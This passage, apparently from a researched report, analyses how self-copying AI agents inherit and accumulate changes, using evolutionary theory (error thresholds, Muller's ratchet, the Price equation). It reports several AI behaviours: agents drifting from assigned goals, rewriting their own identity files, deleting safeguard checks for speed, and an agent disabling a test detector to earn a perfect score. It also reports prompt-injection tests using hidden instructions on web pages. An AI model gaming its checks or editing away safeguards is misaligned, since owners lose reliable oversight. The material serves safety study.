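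Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent managed a fictional investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to protect the environment. The researchers measured drift as

*D* = 0.5 − 0.5 (*S* − *M*) / *T*,

where *S* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *M* the money in stocks that conflict with it, and *T* the total budget. A fund with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in environmental ones has a drift of 0.2. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models stayed at or very near zero.

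The newer models did much worse when they took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, even though they had the correct system prompt and 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. But the effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put a queue of patients in order, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after a similar takeover.

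Whether a copy inherits such drift depends on what it receives. A copy that starts an empty session from unchanged files does not inherit it. If the scaffold saves the transcript and every copy loads it, the transcript acts as another identity file. Many scaffolds instead replace a long session with a summary, which is called *compaction*. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied persona changes in long coding sessions with 23 models and found that compaction did not reliably undo them. A copy that starts from a summary could therefore inherit some of the drift.

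An old session can also stop a corrected instruction from taking effect. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude's reasoning version adopted the new goal. An owner who repairs an agent's SOUL.md may see no improvement until the agent starts a new session.

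*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible. This makes it hard to catch as it happens. If the agent summarizes its work in its notes before anyone notices, the drift can outlast the session.

### How an environment shift becomes inherited

A tool change or environment shift is inherited most directly when the agent saves its response to it in its files or weights. The example agent did this when a full disk led it to add a note about short reports.

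Liu, Yu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents stored what they picked up in several places (their context, new text files, logs, Python code, SOUL.md and skill files), which makes the changes hard to monitor. Agents on less capable models read the posts but did not change their own configuration, while those on MiniMax-M2.1 were especially active in rewriting SOUL.md. Agents whose original SOUL.md prioritized security changed it much less.

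The researchers then gave agents on four models a SOUL.md that a MiniMax agent had rewritten. They tested the agents on 30 web pages containing hidden instructions, such as an order to hand over a password. The table shows how many of the 30 attacks succeeded.

| Model | Original SOUL.md | Rewritten SOUL.md |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
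| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

In total, successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120, so the file seems to have carried a useful habit from one agent to others. Most of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. If the rented model is treated as part of the environment, the table also shows a reaction norm, because successful attacks with the same rewritten file ranged from none to 10 depending on the model.

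The improvement may be due more to Moltbook's content than to self-modification. Of its 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, which Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute to human interference. In their customer service tests, saved experience made most models less safe. Adding a history of highly rated actions raised the share of cases in which ten of the 11 models acted unsafely from at most 10% to between 90% and 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0%.

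An environment can also change what a lineage inherits without any agent editing a file. Suppose 10% of the example agent's descendants have a note telling them to write short reports, and a shortage of disk space lets these agents copy themselves twice as often as the rest. The ratio of agents with the note to agents without it doubles with each round of copying, from 1:9 to 16:9 after four rounds, when agents with the note make up 64% of the population. Freeing disk space removes their advantage but leaves the note in their files. The virus in Luria and Delbrück's experiment selected resistant bacteria in the same way.

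Finally, an agent can change the surroundings its copies later work in. Biologists call this *ecological inheritance*. Young beavers, for example, grow up beside the pond their parents' dam created. The surroundings aren't part of an agent's inherited state as defined here, so this is inheritance only in a wider sense. If the example agent files a year of invoices under the wrong clients in a shared folder, copies that work from the folder will send out wrong bills, even though their own files are correct.

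Menon and colleagues saw something similar in another version of their trading simulation. GPT-4o-mini had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profit. Newer models took over 10 steps after the switch. Most of them recognised the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the environmental stocks the fund already held. They had received both the old transcript and the old portfolio, so it's unclear from this experiment how much each contributed to this behaviour. Giving the same models the old portfolio without the transcript would separate the two effects.

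## Can inherited errors build up until a lineage fails?

Inherited errors can build up until a lineage fails if harmful changes arrive faster than selection or repair removes them. This has happened in populations of very small language models that mutated their own weights. For full-sized agents, the argument still relies mostly on evolutionary theory. Unlike organisms, agents can archive an exact copy of an ancestor and go back to it, but this defence works only if somebody notices that the ancestor's descendants have got worse.

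### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

The table compares Hintze's five modes of reproduction. The genome is again the program code that trains the next model.

| Mode | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates but can't evolve |
| Retrain from a genome | The genome | Errors in reciting it | Training a small model | Selected parts adapt, the rest drifts |
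| Use the weights as the genome | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teach a child | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in reciting the genome | Billions of tokens and days of GPU time | Genome almost intact, knowledge only in part |
| Copy the weights and fine-tune | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

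*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) describes small neural programs that replicated too exactly to evolve, like a copied weight file. The remedy was to have each program leave two mutated offspring in a fixed-size storage space, where new programs overwrote others once it was full.

### Selection on copying errors

In the genome experiments, the same string serves as a program and as training data. A supervising program, which Hintze calls the box, repeats two steps:

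1. It runs the string, which builds a new model and trains it to recite the string.
2. It prompts the new model and records the recital, random errors included, as the next generation's genome.

Most errors in program code are fatal. Hintze gave selection survivable errors to act on by moving the training settings into 48 comment lines, each containing a small piece of arithmetic. Each setting is the sum of several lines, and the program skips any line it can't read, so an error in these lines usually shifts a setting slightly instead of stopping the program. He started with poor settings, and only about 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

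A population of 100 models then competed for computing power. Each model had 40 trillion operations, used some of them to train itself, and produced one offspring for every trillion left over. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The next generation was 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring, so a model could increase its share of the population by training with fewer operations or by copying itself more accurately.

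The population nearly failed at the start. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models were viable. By generation 16, the share of exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted the line break between two comment lines, which disabled both lines. One made the model wider, and the other raised its learning rate (the size of its training steps). All 88 viable models in the last generation descended from the ancestor through both mutations.

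An earlier population died out because Hintze had selected parents by how little they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant with ruined settings barely trained, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population ended in generation 18. A single error was enough to end it, without a slow build-up, because the selection measure favored that error. An owner who copies whichever agent finishes its jobs fastest takes a similar risk.

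### What happens to parts that selection ignores

Hintze also followed three single lineages, each with extra content in its genome. At every step, the best of the children he tested replaced the parent, even if that child was worse.

One genome contained an abridged version of *Moxon's Master*, Ambrose Bierce's tale of a chess-playing machine, as comments that each generation copied but never executed. Hintze selected this lineage for copies that worked and cost little to make, and the cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and two deletions helped shrink it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. The deletions also made every later copy cheaper.

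The second genome contained 100 questions with their answers, and training taught the model to answer them. Selection again did not depend on this content. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed, and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of 100. One question now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" At that rate, each line has about a 0.1% chance of changing per step, and half of the lines would change within about 700 steps.

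The third genome contained a controller, a string of 64 letters that steers a simulated catcher towards small falling blocks and away from large ones. Hintze selected only for the controller's score, which rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. It rose this quickly because the genome included a *self-mutator*, code that made the model vary the controller's letters while reciting the rest of the genome accurately. Meanwhile, errors entered parts of the genome that didn't affect the score. At step 2, a mutation doubled the cost of about two copies in three. At step 97, the self-mutator garbled its own code and could no longer write three of the controller's 12 possible letters.

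An agent's untested rules are in much the same position as the story and the questions. If an owner keeps whichever descendants process the most invoices, selection does nothing to preserve the rule about approved suppliers. The analogy is loose, because these models miscopied characters at random, whereas an agent rewrites whole sentences for a reason.

### Populations that mutated their own weights

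In a further experiment, the weights were the genome. Each model recited a program that copied its 10,761 weights, changing each one with a small probability. The recited text also contained a controller for the falling blocks. The child inherited the altered weights and recited its own text from them. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the start, about 90% of the models were viable and the controller scored 50%.

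| Chance that a weight changes | Average changes per copy | Viable models at the end | Average score at the end | Highest score of any population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | Most populations extinct | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by generation 1,327. At the next-highest rate, 12 did. Biologists call this *mutational meltdown*, in which harmful mutations accumulate in a small population faster than selection removes them, until it dies out. The copying program was especially exposed because it made up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that each model recited, and the mutations hit weights regardless of what those weights did.

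Another 12 populations at the highest rate *froze*. In each, a mutation inserted a comment sign into the line that altered the weights. Python ignored the rest of the line, so the models copied their weights exactly. Such a model has no children with lethal mutations, so its descendants can take over the population. When Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in the new experiment died out. Other populations improved slightly and then stalled, and none came close to a perfect controller.

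Selection therefore pushed these models towards exact copying. An agent that checks its copies with a checksum can copy exactly from the start, so its weights can't melt down in this way unless something else, such as repeated fine-tuning, alters them.

### Teaching a child from the parent's own text

For the teaching mode, Hintze used a pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B. The parent generated text, and a child with the same architecture but random weights learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. The child also trained on a genome containing the code for repeating the process.

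After 2 billion tokens, the child copied the genome well. Of 16 offspring genomes, 13 were viable and 11 were exact copies. It had learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured this by *recovery*, the share of the parent's margin over chance that the child attains:

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance).

For example, if guessing scores 25%, the parent 65% and the child 39%, the recovery is 14/40, or 35%. The child's actual recovery averaged 36% over seven benchmarks. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for its parent, and kept more of the facts for which its parent's confidence was highest. It solved none of the hard programming tasks.

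More training would help, but it is unclear how much. A curve that levels off at a recovery of about 41% fits the data, but a straight line fits equally well. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, as in model collapse. If every generation kept 36% of its parent's margin, 13% of the original margin would remain after two generations and 5% after three. He measured only one generation in full. The single grandchild was trained on far fewer tokens and had no viable offspring.

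### How much these experiments say about agents

Hintze's paper is a single-author preprint. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestral genomes, ran the experiments and analysed the data under his review. In all the tests except teaching, the models had about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each result on drift comes from a single lineage. The only mode he did not test, copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy, is the closest to an agent that retrains itself. He knows of no other study in which a lineage inherits, mutates and selects its training texts.

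Earlier work with self-replicating neural networks gives some independent support. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to output its own weights. When they also had it classify handwritten digits, training favoured classification at the expense of replication. According to *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025), imperfect copying made these networks lose the ability to do the second task after some generations. Later researchers kept lineages stable by training networks to act as "sinks", which draw nearby weight settings towards them, so small copying errors tend to shrink from one generation to the next instead of adding up.

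*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) reports the longest run, in which 1,000 networks, called SeRANNs, evolved for 6,000 generations. Each network inherits a string of 100 bits, which a separate, fixed network translates into Python code for building a new network. Each starts with random weights rather than inherited ones, and learns to classify handwritten digits and copy bit strings. It then copies its own string, and any mistakes are mutations. Better classifiers leave more offspring, and offspring whose code doesn't run die.

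Errors didn't build up in this population, because the networks evolved to copy more accurately. Copies averaged between 2 and 7 mutations in the first 15 generations and 0.04 in the last 500. Much of the early fall came from mutations to a setting that divides training effort between the two tasks. The share of lethal mutations fell too. Shvartzman and Ram explain this by *survival of the flattest*. When mutations are common, a genotype that tolerates them can beat one that performs better but breaks easily.

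Mutations that improved performance sometimes made copying less accurate. One mutation in generation 805 raised a network's classification accuracy from 93% to 96%, but it also raised the network's mutation rate from under 0.02 to 5.5 per copy and cut the share of its offspring that survived from over 99% to 6%. One surviving offspring happened to carry six further mutations that together undid the damage. Unfamiliar input also caused copying errors. When Shvartzman and Ram gave the networks random images instead of digits, the mutation rate was 2.3 times as high.

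Selection reduced mutation in both Hintze's experiments and SeRANN. Mutation never reached zero in the SeRANNs, probably because each generation had to learn to copy from scratch. It did reach zero in Hintze's frozen populations because their programs made a perfect file copy and then added mutations, so disabling one line of code was enough to stop them. Edits to an agent's notes can't be turned off as simply unless somebody locks the file, which would also prevent useful edits.

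### An error threshold for edits

For edits, the error threshold has to count harmful changes per generation instead of errors per copied symbol. Let *U* be the average number of harmful heritable changes that an agent makes before it copies itself. If the changes occur independently, the chance that a copy carries no new ones is e^(−*U*). With σ again standing for the unharmed version's advantage in replication, that version persists if

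σe^(−*U*) > 1, or equivalently *U* < ln σ.

Suppose the unharmed version of the example agent copies itself 1.5 times as fast as its harmed relatives, and each agent makes an average of five edits per generation. If 4% of edits are harmful, *U* is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 and the product is 1.5 × e^(−0.2) = 1.23, so the unharmed version persists. If 20% are harmful, *U* is 1 and the product is 0.55, so selection can't maintain it. The highest *U* at which it can persist is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 harmful edits per generation, which is about 8% of the edits. These figures only illustrate the formula, and real edits depart from its assumptions in several ways.

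Harmful edits are often not independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may make five bad edits in one generation and none in the next four. The average is still one per generation, but 80% of copies have no new harmful edits, and the product is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Clustering bad edits within one agent therefore helps the unharmed version survive. Shared mistakes among siblings have the opposite effect. If the same flawed instruction leads every sibling to delete the supplier rule, no unharmed agent remains for selection to favour.

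The formula also leaves out repair. An agent can test an edit and undo it, or correct an old mistake years later. If tests catch three-quarters of the harmful edits in the 20% case, *U* falls from 1 to 0.25 and the product rises to 1.17. The tests would have to catch about 60% of harmful edits for the product to reach the threshold.

σ measures only how fast agents replicate. Suppose an agent that pays unapproved suppliers copies itself just as fast as one that checks for approval first. Then σ is 1, and σe^(−*U*) is below 1 for any *U* above zero. Even one bad edit in a thousand would eventually erase the supplier rule from the lineage unless somebody repaired it or selected for it. Hintze's story decayed in the same way on a small scale. If skipping the check makes the agent faster, selection spreads the harmful version.

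The formula treats all harm as equal and ignores useful edits. In an improving lineage, the unharmed ancestor may soon be worse than its edited descendants, so losing it may not make the lineage worse.

A lineage can cross the threshold and survive. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish an error threshold, beyond which a population loses its favoured genotype, from an extinction threshold, beyond which lethal mutations wipe out the whole population. The example agent's descendants could all lose the supplier rule and keep multiplying, although the lineage would have failed from the point of view of the owner whose money they spend.

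### Muller's ratchet

A lineage can lose its unharmed version by chance even when selection favours that version. This process is called *Muller's ratchet*, after the American geneticist Hermann Muller. In a population that reproduces without sex, offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful mutations and may gain more. The individuals with the fewest mutations may be rare, and eventually they may all fail to leave offspring by chance. The population's best remaining members then carry more mutations than the ones it lost. Each loss is a *click*, and only a rare mutation that reverses an earlier one can undo it.

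*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains that the ratchet operates only in finite populations, whereas an error threshold can exist even in an infinite one. According to *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, experiments have shown the ratchet's effects in RNA molecules, RNA viruses, bacteria and yeast.

Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, calculate how the ratchet leads to extinction. In their model, every harmful mutation reduces the number of offspring by the same fraction *s*, and the environment can hold at most *K* individuals. When new mutations and selection balance, the expected number of individuals with no harmful mutations is

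*n*₀ = *K* e^(−*U*(1 − *s*)/*s*).

If *n*₀ is below 1, the population will probably lose its last unharmed member, and the ratchet starts to click.

Suppose 1,000 agents each acquire an average of 0.2 harmful edits per generation, as in the 4% case above. If each harmful edit reduces copying by 5%, the number of unharmed agents, *n*₀, is about 22, so the unharmed version is fairly safe for a while. If each reduces copying by only 2%, just one agent in 18,000 would be unharmed, so a population of 1,000 probably has none. Small harms are therefore more likely to start the ratchet, because selection barely acts on them. Tests are also most likely to miss them.

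Suppose an unharmed agent leaves two copies per generation. With harms of 2%, the model predicts three phases:

1. Harmful edits accumulate until the population loses its last unharmed agent, after about 60 generations. By then, the average agent carries about seven harmful edits.
2. The ratchet keeps clicking while the population stays at 1,000, because agents still produce more copies than the environment can hold.
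3. Once the average agent carries more than about 34 harmful edits, it leaves fewer than one copy. The population shrinks and dies out in about 59 more generations.

During the second phase, an owner would get no warning from the number of agents. A larger population would delay extinction only modestly, since Lansch‐Justen and colleagues found that the time to extinction grows with the logarithm of *K*. The mutation rate matters much more. In one set of their simulations, doubling it cut the time to extinction by slightly more than half. Extinction came soonest when mutations were moderately harmful, because selection removes very harmful ones and a population can carry many that do little harm.

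This model also assumes that harms are independent and that nothing reverses them. Sexual reproduction stops the ratchet in many organisms by combining undamaged parts of two genomes. An agent could similarly take its payment rules from one sibling and its retry settings from another, though somebody would have to know which parts were sound.

### Restoring an archived ancestor

An archive can stop the ratchet altogether, because anyone with the files can restart the unharmed version even after every running copy has changed. A thousand versions of the example agent's identity files would fill only about 50 MB, and the owner needs to store just one copy of the 140 GB weight file for each version of the weights.

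The owner then has to decide when to use the archive. A hash mismatch shows that the current SOUL.md differs from the archived one, but not whether the agent has got worse. Correcting a tax rate and deleting a safeguard both change the hash. Restoring the ancestor after every mismatch would stop the agent from learning, so the owner has to notice harm first.

Comparing each agent with its parent is a poor way to detect gradual harm. Suppose the example agent starts with a success rate of 80% and loses one percentage point per generation. On a test of 60 tasks, chance alone shifts the difference between two scores by about seven to nine points, so a one-point loss is too small to detect. After 20 generations, the agent is 20 points below its archived ancestor, and the same test would probably reveal that gap. The ancestor has to be retested under current conditions, because its old score may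 reflect an easier environment or a better search service.

The owner can also read the differences between the old and new files to look for harm that no test covers. This is feasible for 50 KB of identity files, but not for weights.

Restoring an archived agent also loses every useful edit made since it was saved, and the agent may rely on an expired password or a service that no longer exists. If the owner can trace the harm to one file or rule, it's often better to restore only that part. Frequent snapshots help, but a recent one may already contain the error, so the owner should keep some old ones as well.

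An agent that manages its own archive could lose this protection through the kind of edit the archive is meant to guard against. It might delete old snapshots to free disk space, or drop the instruction to compare itself with them. If it judges the comparison by current notes that now place speed above caution, it may prefer itself to its ancestor. The owner can avoid this by keeping the snapshots, their hashes and the test cases on a machine where the agent has no permission to change them.

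## Which of these changes behave like mutation?

Random damage to a weight file and chance differences between training runs behave most like biological mutation. Deliberate edits behave least like it, because the agent makes them to reach a goal. Slips made while rewriting text fall in between, because they are unintended but a given model tends to repeat the same ones. This matters because the simple formulas for the error threshold and Muller's ratchet assume that harmful changes occur independently in each copy and at a steady rate. When that assumption fails, all the copies of one parent can acquire harmful changes at once.

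### Five criteria

A typical mutation meets five criteria:

1. Offspring inherit it.
2. It arises separately in each lineage, so siblings rarely acquire the same one at the same time.
3. It is undirected, meaning that its chance of occurring doesn't depend on whether it would help its carrier.
4. It is usually small compared with the whole genome.
5. It occurs at a rate that doesn't depend on need.

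Biologists define mutation partly by its being inherited and undirected. Its other features are typical but have exceptions. For example, a cell can duplicate a whole chromosome in one generation, and a single changed letter of DNA can give an animal an extra limb, as Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*.

A higher mutation rate doesn't make mutations directed. Starving bacteria, for example, can mutate faster without getting the particular mutations they need. A change can also be intended but undirected. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) deliberately mutates the coefficients of prediction models, but chance determines what each mutation does. The mutations make the average model worse, but a varied group is more likely to contain one that suits new conditions. In tests on simulated data, the mutated group contained the best model after about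 80% of changes in the environment. Kruijssen also writes that modern AI systems don't naturally have heritable variation, which is true of a fixed model but not of an agent that rewrites its own files.

### The channels compared

The table applies the criteria to eight channels. The entries are judgements, and "partly" means that the answer depends on the case.

| Channel | Inherited? | Separate in each lineage? | Undirected? | Usually small? | Rate independent of need? |
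|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying faults | Yes, if no check catches them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Chosen training data | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Rewriting slips | Yes | Partly | Yes, but biased | Partly | Partly |
| Deliberate edits | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Bundled tools | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Remote tools | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
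| Environment shifts | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Training noise falls short of the criteria only because it needs a training run, and an agent may train more often when it is doing badly. Rewriting slips fall short for a similar reason, and also because they are sometimes large, as when a single rewrite wipes out most of an agent's notes. A new bundled tool is also a large change, since it adds a whole program at once. Remote tools and environment shifts fail the first criterion, so they aren't mutations even if they meet the others.

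Copying faults are the most like mutation, but a checksum catches nearly all of them. An agent that checks its copies therefore gets almost all its heritable variation from sources that are less like mutation.

Whether siblings lose a rule independently affects how safe a lineage is. Suppose each of 20 siblings has a 10% chance of losing the rule about approved suppliers. If the losses are independent, the chance that all 20 lose it is one in 10^20, so at least one sibling will almost certainly keep it. If all 20 follow one instruction that has a 10% chance of making them delete the rule, the chance that all 20 lose it is 10%.

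### Undirected with respect to what?

Deliberate edits are harder to classify than they appear in the table, because an edit made to achieve one outcome also affects others. Suppose that, to process invoices faster, the example agent deletes the step that looks up the supplier. The edit is directed with respect to speed, but it may not be directed with respect to spreading or to keeping the ancestor's goals.

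Whether an edit behaves like a mutation in its effect on spreading depends on how the owner picks agents to copy. If she copies the fastest ones, edits meant to increase speed also tend to help an agent spread, even if no agent considers its own copies. If she copies whichever agent is free, speed makes no difference, so these edits help or hinder spreading only by accident, much as mutations do.

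Edits made for speed would be undirected with respect to the ancestor's goals if they strengthened safeguards as often as they weakened them. That seems unlikely, because safeguards take time. An agent looking for steps to cut will remove checks like the supplier check more often than it adds them, even though weakening safeguards is only a side effect of seeking speed.

This fits the results of Shao and colleagues, who found that safe answers became less common in all 12 comparisons of self-trained models. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely in each comparison, and the comparisons had been independent, the chance of 12 falls would be one in 4,096. The true chance is higher because the comparisons reused the same four models, but 12 falls would still be unlikely if the changes were neutral towards safety.

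One could check this for edits by collecting a few hundred that agents made for speed. Reviewers would judge whether each edit made the agent more or less faithful to its original rules, without seeing the stated reasons for it. A roughly even split would mean that the edits behave like mutations with respect to those rules, while a lopsided one would mean that the lineage drifts in a predictable direction.

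### Biased mutation is still undirected

Some biological mutations are also more common than others, a difference biologists call *mutation bias*. Among DNA's four letters, a *transition* exchanges A with G or C with T, and a *transversion* is any other exchange. In *E. coli*, a given transition is about four times as common as a given transversion, and in one study of HIV, 31 of 34 letter changes were transitions. A C followed by a G changes to a T 10 to 50 times as fast as other sites change.

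Some mutations are more common than others, which can be a side effect of how cells repair DNA. This biased mutation is still undirected in the sense that matters here, because a mutation doesn't become more likely when it would help the organism.

Rewriting slips work the same way. A model that tends to shorten text will drop qualifying phrases whether or not the agent's work depends on them. Such a bias can determine what a lineage ends up with, even without selection. Suppose each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping the supplier condition from a file that contains it, and a 0.5% chance of adding it to a file that doesn't. Whatever share of agents has the condition at first, that share approaches

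0.5 / (0.5 + 5) ≈ 9%,

and gets halfway there in about 12 rewrites.

Biology also has borderline cases. Some disease-causing microbes frequently switch surface features on and off, using mechanisms that appear to have evolved because they help lineages survive. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, say it is controversial whether mutation can become biased towards useful outcomes in general. But any such bias in a microbe reflects what helped its ancestors, whereas an agent can read about a problem that none of its ancestors met and write a change to address it.

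### The Price equation

A trait can become rarer in a population because agents without it make more copies, or because agents lose it. The *Price equation*, which George Price published in its general form in 1972, separates these two causes. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives it as follows.

Let *x* be a lineage's share of the population, *f* its fitness (copies per agent) and *z* its value for some trait. Let ⟨*f*⟩ be the mean fitness. After selection, the lineage's share is *xf*/⟨*f*⟩. If its offspring have an average trait value of *z*′, the new population mean is the sum of (*xf*/⟨*f*⟩)*z*′ over all lineages. Subtracting the old mean and rearranging gives

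change in mean *z* = Cov(*f*/⟨*f*⟩, *z*) + Σ (*xf*/⟨*f*⟩)(*z*′ − *z*).

The covariance measures selection. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The sum measures *transmission*, the average difference between offspring and their parents.

Suppose the trait is the share of payments for which an agent checks the supplier, and two lineages start out equal in size. Agents in the careful lineage check the supplier for 80% of payments and leave one copy each, while agents in the hasty lineage check for 40% and leave three. Each agent's copies replace the agent they came from.

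| | Careful lineage | Hasty lineage | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Share before selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Trait before selection | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share after selection | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Trait after exact copying | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Trait if fine-tuning also lowers it by 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, which are 0.5 below and above their mean of 1. The corresponding trait values are 0.2 above and below their mean of 0.6. The covariance is therefore −0.5 × 0.2, or −0.1, so selection lowers the mean trait value from 0.6 to 0.5. Exact copying doesn't change it further, because *z*′ equals *z* in both lineages. Fine-tuning lowers it by another 0.1, to 0.4.

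Checksums can't prevent the first of these losses, in which the average agent checks fewer payments although no file has changed. The second loss comes from changes to the files, and its size depends on which lineage is damaged. If fine-tuning had damaged only the hasty lineage, the mean would have fallen by 0.075, compared with 0.025 if it had damaged only the careful one, because the hasty lineage has three times as many copies.

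The transmission term covers both accidents and deliberate edits, so the equation can't show whether a change was mutation. But when the trait is fitness itself, design can change the term's sign. With exact copying, mean fitness never falls. It increases by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which here is 1/2, so mean fitness goes from 2 to 2.5. In organisms, mutation usually counteracts this increase, because most mutations reduce fitness. Agents that redesign themselves to spread faster would add to it.

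### Harris's tree of designed descendants

Harris also proposes a model for AI systems that design their own successors. He replaces random mutation with an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program suggests successors with certain probabilities, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

In this model, a program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of its descendants' average fitness in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs only descendants with a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one of each, A's line has 3 members after one generation and B's has 2. After ten generations, A's line still has 3 and B's has 1,024. A's exponent is 1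 and B's is 2, so B's line takes over despite its slower start.

Selection among designed successors does not guarantee progress. If every program designed only successors half as fit as itself, fitness would fall towards zero, because selection can act only on the designs that programs produce. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. An agent that can copy its files exactly comes close to meeting the second condition.

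But high fitness is not necessarily good for people. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of real usefulness and successful deception, and evolution increases both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Agents can game objective tests too, as shown by the agent that disabled the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector and earned a perfect score.

Harris uses "directed" in a different sense from the criteria above. His tree is directed because its branches run one way, and the mathematics would work equally well if the programs changed at random and for the worse. He does expect AI systems to design their descendants, and he expects those descendants to differ from their parents far more than organisms do. The model fits today's agents only roughly, because many of their edits are small and an owner can restore an archived ancestor, which the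 tree has no branch for. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, so an agent in it can't borrow a tool or a strategy from another lineage.

### Lo and Zhao on searching for improvements

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust to a changed environment. Under *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage keeps the behaviour it inherited, and the better-suited lineages spread. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. Under *agent-directed* evolution, individuals decide how many variants of themselves to try, generate and test them, and keep the best for further learning.

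The example agent adapts in a Lamarckian way when it discovers that a client wants short reports and records this in its notes. *Instrumental succession* distinguishes Lamarckian inheritance from the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning changes what selection favours but offspring don't inherit the lesson. If every new copy had to discover the client's preference afresh, copies whose files happened to help them discover it quickly might do better and spread. Selection would then change the files without any agent having written down what it learned.

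Lo and Zhao measure adaptation with a simple model. Suppose clients want short reports in 80% of months and long ones in the rest, no agent can tell in advance which, and only agents that guess correctly leave copies. A lineage in which everyone writes short reports dies out in the first month that clients want long ones. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its agents write short reports. If the right share is *p* and the actual share is *f*, the growth lost per generation, in logarithmic units, is

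*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

At *f* = 0.5, the loss is about 0.19, so the lineage grows by a factor about 18% smaller per generation than it could.

When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution removes this loss fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if few individuals start with the right behaviour. Testing more variants always speeds up agent-directed adaptation, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 ln *n* for *n* variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 only doubles it.

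That speed is harmful if the agent measures success incorrectly. Suppose its evaluator uses 95% as the share of months in which clients want short reports. The table shows the results of the same formula with the true share and with 95%.

| Share of agents writing short reports | True loss | Loss according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0 |

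Moving from 50% to 80% is a real improvement. Moving on to 95% gives up most of what the lineage had gained, even though it looks like a further improvement. Lo and Zhao prove that in such a case, more search only moves the lineage toward the wrong target faster. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

An error caused by a flawed evaluator doesn't behave like mutation, because all siblings with that evaluator make the same error and it grows in one direction. Testing more variants helps remove random harmful changes, but it makes this error cause harm sooner unless somebody corrects the evaluator.

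### Evolution without random mutation

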